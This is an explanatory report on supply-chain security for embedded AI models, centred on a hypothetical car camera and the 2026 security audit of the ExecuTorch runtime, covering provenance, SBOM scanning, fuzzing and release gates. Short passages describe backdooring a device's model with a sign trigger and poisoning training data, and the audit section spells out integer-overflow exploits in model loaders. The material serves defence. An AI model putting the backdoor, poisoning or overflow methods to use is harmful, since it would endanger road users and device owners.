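# Securing the development pipeline of embedded AI: provenance records, vulnerability scanning and release gates

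## How an AI model reaches an embedded device, and where it can be tampered with

Embedded AI is a trained machine-learning model that runs inside a device with a dedicated function, such as a car camera, a medical pump or an industrial robot. The device does not send its data to a remote server, so it responds quickly and keeps working without a network connection. It also has little memory, computing power or energy to spare. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually train the model elsewhere, possibly on a large server, and then compress it for the device.

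A CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery) sits between the training server and the device, and automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever its source changes. Besides the source code that an ordinary pipeline starts from, a pipeline for embedded AI takes in datasets, model files and the tools that convert them. Any file that enters or leaves the pipeline is called an artifact, and many artifacts come from outside the company. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects in production use. Those projects resolve to 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code in total. Much of that code serves cloud applications, and a camera maker would need only part of it, but even a small part is too much for a company to read in full.

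### A driver-assistance camera, from checkpoint to car

The example in this section is a hypothetical camera that sits behind a car's windscreen, detects pedestrians in the road ahead and passes their positions to the braking system. Its supplier starts with a checkpoint, a file containing the weights (the learned numbers) of a model that somebody else has trained and published. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on the supplier's own labeled road images until it detects pedestrians reliably. They do this in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework, and save the result as a new checkpoint.

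That checkpoint still depends on PyTorch and Python, which are too large for the camera. The PyTorch project offers a separate set of tools, ExecuTorch, for phones, embedded systems and microcontrollers. PyTorch's *Welcome to the ExecuTorch Documentation* describes the steps. Engineers export the model, which captures its operations as a fixed graph. They then adapt the graph to the camera's chip and quantize it, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The result is a single .pte file. On the camera, a library called the runtime loads this file and computes the model's outputs. PyTorch gives the base size of the C++ runtime as 50 kilobytes.

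The pipeline then compiles the runtime, the camera's drivers, image libraries and the supplier's own code into a firmware image, which is the device's complete software. The supplier signs the image, and the carmaker sends it to vehicles over the mobile network.

Real driver-assistance software is built in much the same way. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) examines three open-source driving systems: Autoware, Apollo and openpilot. All three use C and C++ where speed matters and Python for tooling and machine-learning work. Openpilot is the most like the camera; it handles lane keeping and adaptive cruise control while the driver stays responsible.

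Each stage leaves an artifact behind, and different people are in a position to change it.

| Stage | Artifact | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labeling data | Labeled road images | A data vendor, an annotator, anyone with write access to the storage |
| Downloading a model | Published checkpoint | Its publisher, a thief of the publisher's account, the hosting site |
| Fine-tuning | New checkpoint | Staff with access to the training machines, the maintainer of any Python package on them |
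| Export and quantization | .pte file | Whoever controls the conversion tools or the machine that runs them |
| Building | Firmware image | Contributors to the runtime and libraries, an intruder on the build server |
| Signing and delivery | Update package | Anyone who holds the signing key or controls the update server |
| Use on the road | Installed firmware and model | The owner, a workshop, a thief, a remote intruder |

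An attacker can tamper with the model on a finished device as well as the code. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, outline an attack in which someone extracts a traffic-sign model from a device, implants a backdoor and puts the model back. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, here a marking on a road sign. Their survey is about phones, and they caution that many of the attacks they reviewed rely on strong assumptions about the deployment. Someone attacking the camera would also have to get past whatever protects its firmware.

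### The basic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Suppose the supplier reviews a checkpoint in March and records its hash. If the pipeline fetches the checkpoint again in June and computes a different hash, the file has changed. Pinning a dependency means naming it by its exact hash, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.

A matching hash proves only that two files are identical, so a signature is needed to show who vouches for a file. The signer computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The camera stores the supplier's public key and refuses firmware whose signature fails this check. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign firmware that passes it.

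Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and it often includes provenance. For example, a build service might attest that it produced a firmware image from a particular source revision on the third of June. How far the attestation can be trusted depends on how hard the build service is to subvert, and a published specification grades build services on this.

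A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The camera's SBOM might include version 2.1 of an image-decoding library. If researchers find a flaw in that version and it receives a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, a scanner can match the CVE against the SBOM, and the supplier learns within minutes which cameras contain the flaw.

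A security gate is a pipeline step that stops a release unless stated conditions hold. The camera's pipeline could refuse to build firmware if the hash of the .pte file differs from the hash that the test team approved. A hash check helps only if a mismatch stops the process. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a paper on the car industry's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), reports tests on several cars. In one car, a vehicle computer went ahead with an upgrade whether or not the hash of the firmware package was correct, and the testers ran modified firmware on it.

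### Four problems and their remedies

Programmers can also introduce flaws by honest mistake. A programmer working on the runtime might read a length from the model file and forget to compare it with the size of the buffer, so that a malformed file overwrites memory. Haque and colleagues cite studies that found such memory-safety flaws remain common and exploitable in C and C++. The remedy is secure coding, which means checking every input, having a second person review the code, using tools to search the source for dangerous patterns, and testing the program with deliberately malformed files. Vulnerability scanning helps with flaws that other people have already found and published.

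Scanning for CVEs is a poor defense against maliciously altered code, because a hostile release has no CVE on the day it appears. Careful programming by the supplier does not protect against it. The camera's training machines are exposed to this risk. Haque and colleagues cite a study of the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python packages, that found 4,669 malicious package files; 75% of the flagged packages had reached end users' projects. Provenance, in the form of pinned dependencies, signatures and attestations, helps by letting the pipeline reject code that did not come from the expected place. However, Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an intruder inside the pipeline can add malicious code and still obtain valid signatures, because the legitimate build system made the file.

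An attacker can tamper with a model without touching the code by altering its training data. If the attacker relabels some of the road images, or adds images with a trigger in them, the supplier's own training produces bad weights. Every later hash check passes because these are the weights the training produced. In ordinary software, a suspicious company could repeat the build and compare the results. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for training because the order in which a graphics processor schedules its work and the rounding of its arithmetic vary between runs. The differences build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure give different weights. The supplier therefore depends on records made at the time, which should state the source of each batch of images, the hash of each dataset version and who labeled it. Such records cannot prove that the images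 were sound, but they let the supplier notice a later change and trace a bad batch to the models that used it.

An altered model is one that someone edits or swaps after training. Hashes and signatures detect such changes well, provided that someone compares the file in the firmware with the file that training produced. Export and quantization complicate this comparison because they legitimately change the file, so each conversion needs its own record.

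Inspecting the model cannot replace these records. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained artifacts, whose behavior nobody can infer by inspection, from symbolic artifacts such as scripts and configuration files, whose behavior a person can work out by reading them. The camera's detector can therefore only be checked by testing it on images, and the tests will miss a backdoor if no test image contains the trigger.

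Release gates are needed because a scan result or a missing attestation has no effect unless it can stop a release. The gates also need protection, because their tests and pass marks are stored in a file in the pipeline. An insider who lowers the required detection rate in that file can get a bad model into cars without changing the model. A single gate at the end is not enough. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes supply-chain security and the integrity of models and other artifacts in all four of its phases, from design to operation.

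### Why devices are harder to secure than servers

Much of the camera's software is written in C and C++, which have no single package manager (a tool that fetches a project's libraries and records their versions). *Analyzing C/C++ Library Migrations at the Package-level* (2025) covers seven package management tools in its study of 19,943 projects. Many developers use no package manager and copy the source files they need.

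SBOM generators largely miss such copies. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) planted their own components in small test programs in six languages, so that they knew what should be found, and ran five widely used generators on them. None of the five found components added as copied source files, or the C library that the compiler had statically linked, that is, copied into the finished program, as firmware libraries often are. The planted components were not publicly known, and a generator might recognize a well-known library more easily. But the team also read the generators' code and found that they mostly parse files created by package managers. Only one scanned source files for dependencies, and only with non-default options.

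A component missing from the SBOM gets no CVE match, and its fix tends to arrive late or never. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a median delay of 27 weeks before patches reached variants of copied files. *UniBOM* (2025), a tool for firmware in connected devices, partly addresses this problem by adding a scanner that looks for libraries in build scripts and source code.

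Conversion is a second difficulty. Server operators sometimes quantize models, but quantization is practically required for the camera. The quantized detector can behave differently from the checkpoint with the same name, so test results for the checkpoint may not apply to the file that ships.

Cars also last a long time. *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (S&P Global Mobility, 2025) put the average age of the 289 million vehicles in operation in the United States at 12.8 years, and by December 2026 a Toyota executive put it at a record 13 years (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). These cars are still in use, so their full lifetimes will be longer. In a fleet of constant size, S&P's scrappage rate of 4.5% a year would imply an average lifetime of about 22 years. A supplier that wants to fix the camera in its fifteenth year needs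 the old compiler, the old conversion tools and the training records, and some of the projects it copied code from will have shut down by then.

Even an available fix takes longer to reach a car than a website, whose operator can install a patch in an afternoon and undo it if something breaks. A new runtime version in the car's camera may do its arithmetic slightly differently, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that such implementation choices can change a model's numerical results even when its weights stay the same. A pedestrian whom the old firmware barely detected might then fall below the detection threshold. The supplier therefore has to repeat its safety tests before it ships even a one-line security fix. This gives it a reason to release fixes in batches, which leaves flaws unpatched in cars on the road in the meantime.

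Finally, the attacker can have physical access to the device. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists five attackers to plan for: the owner, a workshop, a third party with minutes or hours of access to someone else's car, an analyst with a spare unit from the parts market, and a remote intruder who can already run code. The analyst has unlimited time, and if every camera of the same type shares a secret, extracting it from one unit exposes it for all of them.

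Secure boot is a common protection in which the chip checks the firmware's signature each time it starts. *From bits to atoms* (2026) explains that malicious firmware can persist across restarts without secure boot, and that a debug port left open after development may let an attacker read memory or bypass secure boot. A fault attack can also defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's power supply or hitting the chip with an electromagnetic pulse so that it skips an instruction. One fault is enough to bypass the signature check if the skipped instruction is part of it. Breier and Hou estimate that the equipment costs tens of dollars for disturbing the voltage and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses.

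They also reviewed ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Ten cases are few, but they suggest that the code around the signature check deserves at least as much care as the cryptography. Formal risk ratings can hide this, because two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, give every attack that needs physical access the lowest feasibility rating, however weak the device.

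Small devices cannot use every defense that a server can. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarize an earlier survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, which found that disguising the model and even TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, require too much computation for these devices. They can still use secure boot and memory read-out protection.

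## Secure coding: the 2026 audit of the ExecuTorch runtime

Besides weights, a .pte file holds the numbers that the camera's runtime uses to determine how much memory to reserve, where each block of weights begins and which operation to run next. If the runtime uses one of these numbers without checking it, anyone who can alter the file may be able to corrupt the camera's memory. In early 2026 three security consultants searched ExecuTorch for such missing checks and found dozens.

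The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) commissioned the audit from the security company Trail of Bits. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) describes nine engineer-weeks of review between January 12 and February 11. It reports 42 findings: 8 of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and 1 undetermined. It classifies 32 of them as data validation failures, where the code uses a value without first checking that it is sound.

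Nine engineer-weeks is not much for a library of this size, and the auditors did not cover all of it. They concentrated on the C++ runtime and model loading, and the Python tools that export a model were not a primary focus. They looked at only four of ExecuTorch's many backends, the parts that hand work to a particular chip or arithmetic library: XNNPACK, Vulkan, CUDA and Cadence. A camera built around Arm's Ethos-U processor or a Qualcomm chip would run backend code that they did not review in depth. Cygan and colleagues were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered".

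The auditors advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the validation had improved a great deal. The camera loads only the model in its signed firmware, so an attacker would have to replace the .pte file before signing, for instance on the machine that converts the checkpoint. Someone with that access could already make the detector miss pedestrians. A memory flaw in the runtime could also let them run their own code on the camera, which sends positions to the braking system.

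### A sum that wraps round

The most common flaw in the audit was arithmetic that did not check for integer overflow. A 32-bit chip stores whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a sum goes past that maximum, the count starts again from zero, as a car's odometer does after 99,999.

It did most damage in bounds checks. A .pte file lists segments of data, each with an offset (where it starts) and a size. Before reading a segment, ExecuTorch's loaders checked that it ended inside the file:

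`offset + size <= file_size`

Suppose the file is 65,536 bytes long, and an attacker sets the offset to 4,294,967,280 and the size to 32. Their sum, 4,294,967,312, is too large for 32 bits, so the chip subtracts 4,294,967,296 and keeps 16. Since 16 is less than 65,536, the check passes. If the file is already in memory, the loader then adds the offset to the file's starting address. This sum wraps too and gives an address 16 bytes before the file, so the first half of the 32-byte segment is memory that belongs to something else.

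The safe form subtracts the size from the limit and never adds the two untrusted numbers together:

`size <= file_size && offset <= file_size - size`

The second comparison now checks 4,294,967,280 against 65,504 and fails, so the loader rejects the file. The first comparison is still needed because without it, an attacker could give a size larger than the file, and the subtraction would wrap round to a huge number.

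Addition can still overflow on a 64-bit processor, but at a higher limit. In an example from Cygan and colleagues, an offset of 2^64 − 256 plus a size of 512 wraps around to 256.

The auditors rated this flaw high in three loaders that read a model from a file and low in a loader that reads a model already in memory, although all four contain the same faulty addition. They also rated the flaw harder to exploit in the in-memory loader, because they assumed that small devices typically use it for a model built into the firmware or fetched from trusted storage, where an attacker has trouble placing a hostile file. That assumption might no longer hold if the camera's supplier later sent models to cars separately from the firmware, even with the loader unchanged.

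Multiplication can wrap too. The runtime calculated how much memory a tensor (an array of numbers that the model computes with) needs by multiplying its number of elements by the size of one element. The auditors built a file containing a tensor of 2,097,152 × 2,097,152 × 1,048,576 elements. That is 2^62 elements of 4 bytes each, and the total of 2^64 bytes wraps to zero. A tensor of zero bytes passes any size check, so the runtime placed it in a 64-byte buffer. An operation in the same file then filled the tensor with a value the auditors had chosen. Only the first 12 elements fit, and the runtime kept writing over neighboring memory until the process crashed. The auditors judged that an attacker who chose the operation and value well might gain control of the program. On a 32-bit chip, 2^30 such elements would be enough to reach zero.

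### Verification that a build could leave out

ExecuTorch stores the structure of a .pte file as a FlatBuffer, a data format from Google. A program can read a FlatBuffer without unpacking it, by following offsets stored in the file from one field to the next. Reading it this way saves memory and time on a small device, but an invalid offset can make the program read outside the file. The FlatBuffers library therefore includes a verifier, which goes through the structure once and checks that the offsets stay within bounds.

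ExecuTorch ran the verifier only if an application requested the stricter of two levels of checking. Even then, a build option could leave the verifier out of the compiled runtime to save space. Cygan and colleagues found that in such a build, the runtime logged that verification was not available and loaded the file anyway. With only the basic level of checking, a 64-byte file containing one false offset made the runtime read outside its buffer.

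A check like this is weak because the person who needs it may not know that it is missing. A reviewer may see a request for verification in the camera's source code without knowing that another engineer has switched off the build option to save flash memory. The desktop test build may still include the verifier, so a malformed file fails there but loads on the camera. The runtime would be safer if it rejected the file whenever verification is unavailable. The supplier can also test for the problem by loading a known bad file on the exact build it intends to ship.

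The XNNPACK backend, which passes work to Google's arithmetic library for CPUs, had a different gap. It reads a second FlatBuffer nested inside the .pte file, but its code never called the verifier on that FlatBuffer.

FlatBuffer verification also covers only the structure of the data, so developers have to write a separate check for what the values mean. For example, ExecuTorch expects a list giving the order of a tensor's dimensions, such as 0, 1, 2. Its own check confirmed only that each entry was below 3, so it accepted 0, 0, 0, which is well formed in a FlatBuffer. The runtime then filled in only one of the three step lengths that it uses to find elements in memory, and the other two kept whatever values were there before.

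### What each tool found

The auditors read the code and also used automated tools for static analysis, which examines source code without running it, and fuzzing, which runs the program on large numbers of malformed inputs. Among the static analysis tools, CodeQL runs queries about how values move through a program, Semgrep looks for code that matches a written pattern, and Cppcheck looks for common C and C++ mistakes.

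| Tool | What the auditors found with it |
|---|---|
| CodeQL, existing queries | One low-severity pointer error, in a profiling tool |
| Cppcheck | Nothing in ExecuTorch's own code; possible memory flaws in third-party code |
| Semgrep, existing rules | Nothing new |
| Semgrep, five custom rules | 26 further variants of flaws already found |
| Clang compiler, extra warnings | 944 warnings |
| libFuzzer, a fuzzing tool | 23 findings listed |

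Cygan and colleagues credit CodeQL with the pointer error in the finding itself, but they also list the error under fuzzing. The existing Semgrep rules matched one flaw, which the auditors had already reported. The flaw is in a debugging tool that loads pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened.

The existing queries and rules included Trail of Bits' private collections as well as public ones, so a customer could not simply have bought a better set. A general-purpose tool cannot detect that a number comes from a file an attacker might write. If it flagged every addition that could overflow, nobody would read the results. For example, the auditors thought most of the compiler warnings were harmless, but any dangerous ones were hidden among hundreds that looked the same.

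The custom rules worked because the auditors wrote them after finding a flaw by other means. They had seen an unsafe addition in one bounds check, so they wrote a pattern for additions inside ExecuTorch's own checking macro and found 12 more. A rule for element-size multiplication found 4, and one for functions that multiply a list of numbers found 10. The other two rules found nothing. Not all 26 are exploitable. Some are in example programs, but these still matter because developers copy them.

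Word size can also affect what a code analysis finds. The auditors published a CodeQL query for overflow in bounds checks that skips 64-bit arithmetic, because they considered overflow much less likely there. The query should therefore flag the loaders' `offset + size` in a build for a 32-bit camera chip but skip it in a build for a 64-bit desktop. For this reason, a supplier should analyze the build that it ships on the device.

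### How the fuzzing worked

Fuzzing produced more than half of the findings, with a setup that Cygan and colleagues call relatively simple. It works as follows.

1. An engineer writes a harness, a small program that takes any string of bytes, treats it as a .pte file, loads it and tries to run the model. The auditors had a language model draft theirs.
2. The engineer supplies a collection of sample files and a dictionary of byte strings that matter in the format, such as the version marker "ET12" and the names of common operations. Without the marker, nearly every random file would fail at the first check.
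3. The fuzzer changes a sample at random, runs the harness on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. Over many rounds the files get deeper into the runtime.
4. AddressSanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program, stops the run at the first memory access outside a permitted area. This matters because a stray read often has no visible effect. A time limit (the auditors used one second) catches endless loops.
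5. The fuzzer saves each file that caused a failure. An engineer reproduces the failure on a clean build, finds the cause and fixes it, and keeps the file as a test for later versions.

A file of only 69 bytes crashed the runtime because it lacked a field that the code used without checking that it was present.

The runtime reserved as much memory as a file specified, and the fuzzer generated a file that specified 189 gigabytes. Runs like this stop before they reach the later code, so the auditors warned that the flaw created a blind spot in testing, which could hide other flaws.

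Fuzzing was also less effective at finding the worst flaws than the count of 23 suggests. Only two of the eight high-severity findings are on the fuzzing list. Of the other six, four were in code that the published harness could not reach. The harness loaded models from memory, so it never ran the loaders that read files. It supplied its own temporary memory, so it never used the faulty fallback allocator. It did not include the Vulkan backend or run the Python tools. The camera's supplier would need a harness that includes the backend for its own chip and sets up memory as the camera does.

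### What a release gate would have caught

Suppose the camera's pipeline had a gate that ran CodeQL, Cppcheck and Semgrep with their existing rules on ExecuTorch's own code, and blocked the release if any of them reported a flaw. On the January 2026 code, it would have stopped the release over two flaws, the pointer error and the pickle loading, both in developer tools that a finished camera does not need. Once engineers had fixed them, the gate would have let through a runtime with at least six high-severity memory flaws.

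This is one audit of one library, and the same tools may do better elsewhere. They are cheap and catch some mistakes on the day a programmer makes them, but a clean report is poor evidence that a parser for model files is safe.

A stronger gate would add fuzzing with AddressSanitizer, a replay of every file that has ever crashed the runtime, and a custom rule for each kind of flaw already found. It would also reject new compiler warnings. Cygan and colleagues recommend clearing the existing warnings first and then having the compiler treat any warning as an error, since developers would soon switch off a gate that fails on 944 old warnings. Fuzzing has no natural end, so the supplier must choose how long to run it. An hour without a crash on each change, with longer runs overnight, is reasonable, though inputs that the fuzzer did not try could still cause a crash.

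### The repairs

The auditors returned from April 27 to April 29, 2026 to examine the fixes. Cygan and colleagues judged 37 of the 42 findings resolved, including 7 of the 8 high-severity ones. They judged 3 others partially resolved and 2 unresolved. The ExecuTorch team had also turned verification on by default, extended its fuzzing and added a layer that validates a program when the runtime loads it.

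Both unresolved findings are low in severity and involve XNNPACK. One is an endless loop that starts when two steps of a model depend on each other's output. The fault is in XNNPACK's own code, and the ExecuTorch team chose not to address it. The other is a missing limit on the dimensions of a tensor. The team had not agreed on a reasonable one. A general library has to serve large language models as well as small detectors, but the camera's supplier knows the dimensions of its one model and could set a tight limit itself.

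Two of the partial fixes concern the compiler warnings and the oversized memory requests. The team had reduced the warnings, and the runtime now rejects memory requests with negative sizes but still has no upper limit.

The third partial fix is for a high-severity flaw found after another was repaired. A programmer had written the inequality in a bounds check the wrong way round, so the runtime accepted a stored block of data smaller than the tensor it was for. The team reversed the inequality, but fuzzing the repaired code showed that a hostile file could make the runtime copy an input, such as a camera image, into a block inside the loaded .pte file. The copying took place after verification and overwrote the offsets stored beside the block. A programmer had left a comment there that the runtime should guarantee that this data is never modified. In open-source builds, the team disabled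 the old file layout that allows the problem, but its internal builds still accepted that layout at the time of the review.

A fix in ExecuTorch's repository does not protect a camera that contains an older copy. OSTIF advises users to update to the most recent release, and the supplier would then have to repeat its safety tests. The fix review, which took three days, was narrower than the audit. It covered only the individual repairs, so it is not evidence that undiscovered flaws are gone.

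### The record of another runtime

ExecuTorch's closest counterpart, LiteRT, takes a similar approach. LiteRT is Google's runtime for phones and embedded devices, called TensorFlow Lite until 2024. It also stores models as FlatBuffers, and its C++ interface has one function that verifies a model file before loading it and another that loads the file without verifying it.

TensorFlow's security advisories describe similar flaws. In CVE-2020-15211, the format used the index −1 to mark an absent optional tensor. The loading code accepted −1 for every tensor, including required ones, so a crafted model could read and write just outside an array. CVE-2021-29605 was an integer overflow in calculating the size of a small array that the runtime uses throughout. The developers fixed it by correcting one line, but the code still stored sizes in a type that was too small for them, and in early 2022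 they had to publish CVE-2022-23558 for another overflow in creating the same kind of array.

ExecuTorch has published advisories of its own, such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026), which describes an integer overflow in model loading. The number of advisories is not evidence of which runtime is safer, because it depends on how hard people have looked for flaws. The similarity of the flaws is more informative, since both teams wrote C++ code to read untrusted numbers from a compact file format and made mistakes with sizes and indexes. A supplier that switched runtimes would still need to fuzz the new one.

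### Coding rules

Car suppliers already follow coding standards such as MISRA C, which the British motor industry first drew up for C in vehicles, and CERT C, a set of security rules from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. ExecuTorch is written in C++, for which MISRA and the institute publish related standards.

Some of the rules closely match the audit's findings. CERT C rule INT30-C requires programmers to ensure that unsigned arithmetic does not wrap, which would have ruled out the unsafe bounds checks. MISRA C forbids casting away the "const" label that marks data as read-only, as ExecuTorch did with the data inside the .pte file. It also forbids most conditions that can never be false. The auditors found one in a loop meant to count down until its counter fell below zero. The counter was unsigned and could not go negative, so the loop never ended. A checking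 tool can reliably find casts and conditions like these.

Checking for wrapping is much harder, because a tool has to work out how large each number can get. MISRA C:2012 has a rule on unsigned wrapping, but it covers only constant expressions, whose values the compiler already knows. A separate directive requires programmers to check values from external sources. ExecuTorch's programmers had checked the offset and size, but their check was wrong. General rules would not have helped them notice that an inequality was the wrong way round, or that 0, 0, 0 is not a valid order of dimensions.

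Rules also need consistent enforcement. ExecuTorch had functions for overflow-safe arithmetic, and Cygan and colleagues note that its basic memory allocator used them. A programmer then wrote a variant of that allocator with plain addition, which became one of the eight high-severity findings. In the Python code, the lines that load pickle files include a comment that turns off the warning against doing so. A gate that enforces a coding standard should also list every exemption and require a second person to approve each one.

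### Memory-safe languages

The auditors suggested a memory-safe language such as Rust or Go for the next generation of the library. In these languages, a program that tries to access an element outside an array's bounds stops with an error (a "panic") before it can read or write that memory. Cygan and colleagues expect this to mitigate most of the vulnerabilities they found and make them practically impossible to exploit.

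By default, Rust checks for integer overflow in debug builds but not in release builds, so in the worked example, the faulty sum on the camera would still come to 16 and the check would still pass. The program would then try to take the part of the file from byte 4,294,967,280 to byte 16, and Rust would stop it because the start comes after the end. If a compiler option turned on overflow checks, Rust would stop the program at the addition.

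Judging by their descriptions, at least ten of the 42 findings could also have occurred in a memory-safe language such as Rust. In three, the runtime already stopped deliberately when it encountered a value of the wrong type, and in a fourth, an unhandled error ended the program. Three more are oversized memory requests and two are endless loops, which are as easy to write in Rust as in C++. The tenth is the pickle loading, which happens in Python, already a memory-safe language.

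Panics matter more in a driver-assistance camera than in many programs, because a system that stops on a malformed file also stops detecting pedestrians. Stopping is still far better than running an attacker's code, but the supplier has to decide what the system does next, such as returning to the previous model and telling the driver that the function is unavailable.

A rewrite would also leave some C and C++ in place. A Rust runtime could call XNNPACK or a chip maker's driver only through code marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot check what the called code does. For a product already in development, a more realistic step is to use Rust only for the part that reads and validates the .pte file, and to pass only data it has checked to the existing C++ code.

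## Scanning for known vulnerabilities: the ExecuTorch advisories of 2025

Code review and fuzzing can find flaws that nobody has reported. A vulnerability scanner is quick enough to run on every build, but it finds a flaw only if a published record matches an entry in the SBOM.

On August 7, 2025, Meta, which started PyTorch, published records for two flaws in ExecuTorch, CVE-2025-54949 and CVE-2025-54951. Both are heap buffer overflows in model loading, in which the program goes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running. How soon the camera supplier's scanner could report them depended on which database it read.

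### From a commit to a release number

The original records contained no release number. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54951 (GCVE-0-2025-54951)* (2025), a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, gives the affected range as "prior to commit cea9b23a...". A commit is a recorded change to a project's source code, identified by a unique hash. However, most SBOMs list releases such as 0.6.0, and hashes alone don't show which of two commits came first.

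| Date | State of the records |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Meta publishes both CVEs with a commit and no severity score |
| August 12, 2025 | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a score of 9.8 to both; GitHub reviews its own entries |
| By October 6, 2025 | GitHub's entries cover the Python, Android and Swift packages below release 0.7.0 |
| By May 7, 2026 | GitHub's entry for CVE-2025-54951 has a corrected name for the Swift package |
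| June 29, 2026 | The Python advisory database adds both |

A usable release number first appeared in the advisory database run by GitHub, which also hosts the ExecuTorch repository. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-54949 executorch* (2025) reproduces GitHub's entry as of August 12, which already marked every Python release below 0.7.0 as vulnerable. CIRCL's *ghsa-9m39-3mf3-xwch* (2025) shows that the entry also listed the Android and Swift packages by October 6.

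The Swift entry in GCVE's *GHSA-XC7W-R669-48PF* (2025), a copy from October, lists the package as "executorch". OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-r669-48pf* (2025), last modified in May 2026, lists it as "github.com/pytorch/executorch", the identifier Swift's package tools use. A scanner that compared names exactly would have missed the package until somebody corrected the entry.

The Python database lists the flaws under its own numbers, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-333* (2026) gives the publication date of the first as June 29, 2026. A pipeline that relied on the Python database alone would have reported none of these flaws for almost eleven months, whereas one that read GitHub's database could match the Python package within five days.

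### How a scanner matches a component

Most matching relies on a package URL, a standard way of writing a component's name. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes the format, which gives the package's type, name and version in that order. For example, release 0.6.0 of the ExecuTorch package for Python is written `pkg:pypi/executorch@0.6.0`.

1. An SBOM generator reads the files that a package manager leaves behind and writes a package URL for each component.
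2. The scanner looks for advisories with the same type and name, here "pypi" and "executorch".
3. It compares the version with the range in each advisory. Since 0.6.0 is below 0.7.0, it reports both CVEs.

Small differences in the name can break the second step. Reichmann and colleagues found three spellings of the same Java package in the output of different generators. The third step can also mislead, because a version number doesn't show exactly what code a package contains. GitHub's entry for CVE-2025-54951 marks three release candidates for version 0.7.0 of the Android package as vulnerable. They sort before 0.7.0, but some may already contain the fix.

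Other scanners match on CPE, a scheme for naming vendors and products that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses. Analysts at NIST, which runs the NVD, traditionally attached these names to each CVE. CIRCL's copy of the NVD record for CVE-2025-54951 has the status "Awaiting Analysis" and no list of affected products, so a scanner that depended on this list would have missed the flaw. Linux distributions also track vulnerabilities, but Debian's page on a related ExecuTorch flaw, *CVE-2025-54952*, marks it "NOT-FOR-US", the label for software that Debian does not package.

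The camera's supplier has two copies of ExecuTorch. One is the Python package on the machine that exports the model. The other is the C++ runtime, whose source files an engineer copied into the firmware project. The scanner reports the Python package, somebody upgrades it to 0.7.0, and the next scan is clean. The camera still contains the old runtime, which the scanner missed because the SBOM generator never listed the copied files.

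If an engineer adds the runtime to the SBOM by hand as source code from GitHub, its type is "github", which matches none of the types in GitHub's advisory (Python, Maven and Swift). The supplier therefore needs a scanner that accepts commits, or one with its own records for copied code. The security company Snyk keeps such records. Snyk's *Integer Overflow or Wraparound Affecting pytorch/executorch package, versions [0,]* (2025) covers the related flaw CVE-2025-54952, but it marks all versions as affected and no fix as published, so the scanner would keep raising an alarm after the supplier had updated.

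### Testing the copied commit

The original wording, "prior to commit", suits copied source better than a release number does. Suppose the engineer copied release 0.6.0 and recorded its commit. The supplier can download ExecuTorch's public repository with its full history and run this command in it:

`git merge-base --is-ancestor ede82493dae6d2d43f8c424e7be4721abe5242be <copied commit>`

The long hash identifies the commit that fixes CVE-2025-54949. Every Git commit points to the commit or commits it was built on, and the command follows these links backward from the copied commit. If it reaches the fix, the fix is an ancestor of the copy, and the command exits with status 0. Status 1 means that the copy's history does not include the fix, which is the expected result for release 0.6.0. Any other status is an error, caused for example by a mistyped hash or a download that left out part of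 the history. A gate should therefore pass only on status 0. CVE-2025-54951 has a different fix, so it needs a second run with that fix's hash.

Comparing dates would be easier but unreliable, because developers often prepare a release on a side branch, where a commit made in June can lack a fix that entered the main branch in May.

The ancestor test can also be wrong when a maintainer copies the fix onto a release branch. Git gives the copy a new hash, so the test reports a fixed runtime as vulnerable. Checking this false alarm takes the supplier an hour of reading. It is more dangerous when the test reports a vulnerable runtime as fixed. This can happen because the test examines only ExecuTorch's history, not the files in the camera's firmware. A later commit may have removed the fix, or the supplier's own edits may have overwritten it.

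A second check can search those files for the flawed code itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), as modified in August 2026, includes signatures of that code. One is a hash of the function `et_copy_index`, which copies a tensor into a position in another tensor. Another is a set of 13 hashes of lines from the same file, with a threshold of 0.9 so that a copy still matches after small edits elsewhere. A tool that computes the same hashes from the camera's source can find the flaw even if nobody recorded which commit the engineer copied.

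The same OSV record shows why the supplier should not match on tag names, the labels developers attach to releases. Its list of affected tags stops at v0.2.0-rc1, whereas the Python entry for the same flaw runs to 0.6.0, probably because the later tags are on side branches outside the fix's history. Matching on tag names would therefore miss a camera recorded as "v0.6.0".

### How accurate SBOMs are

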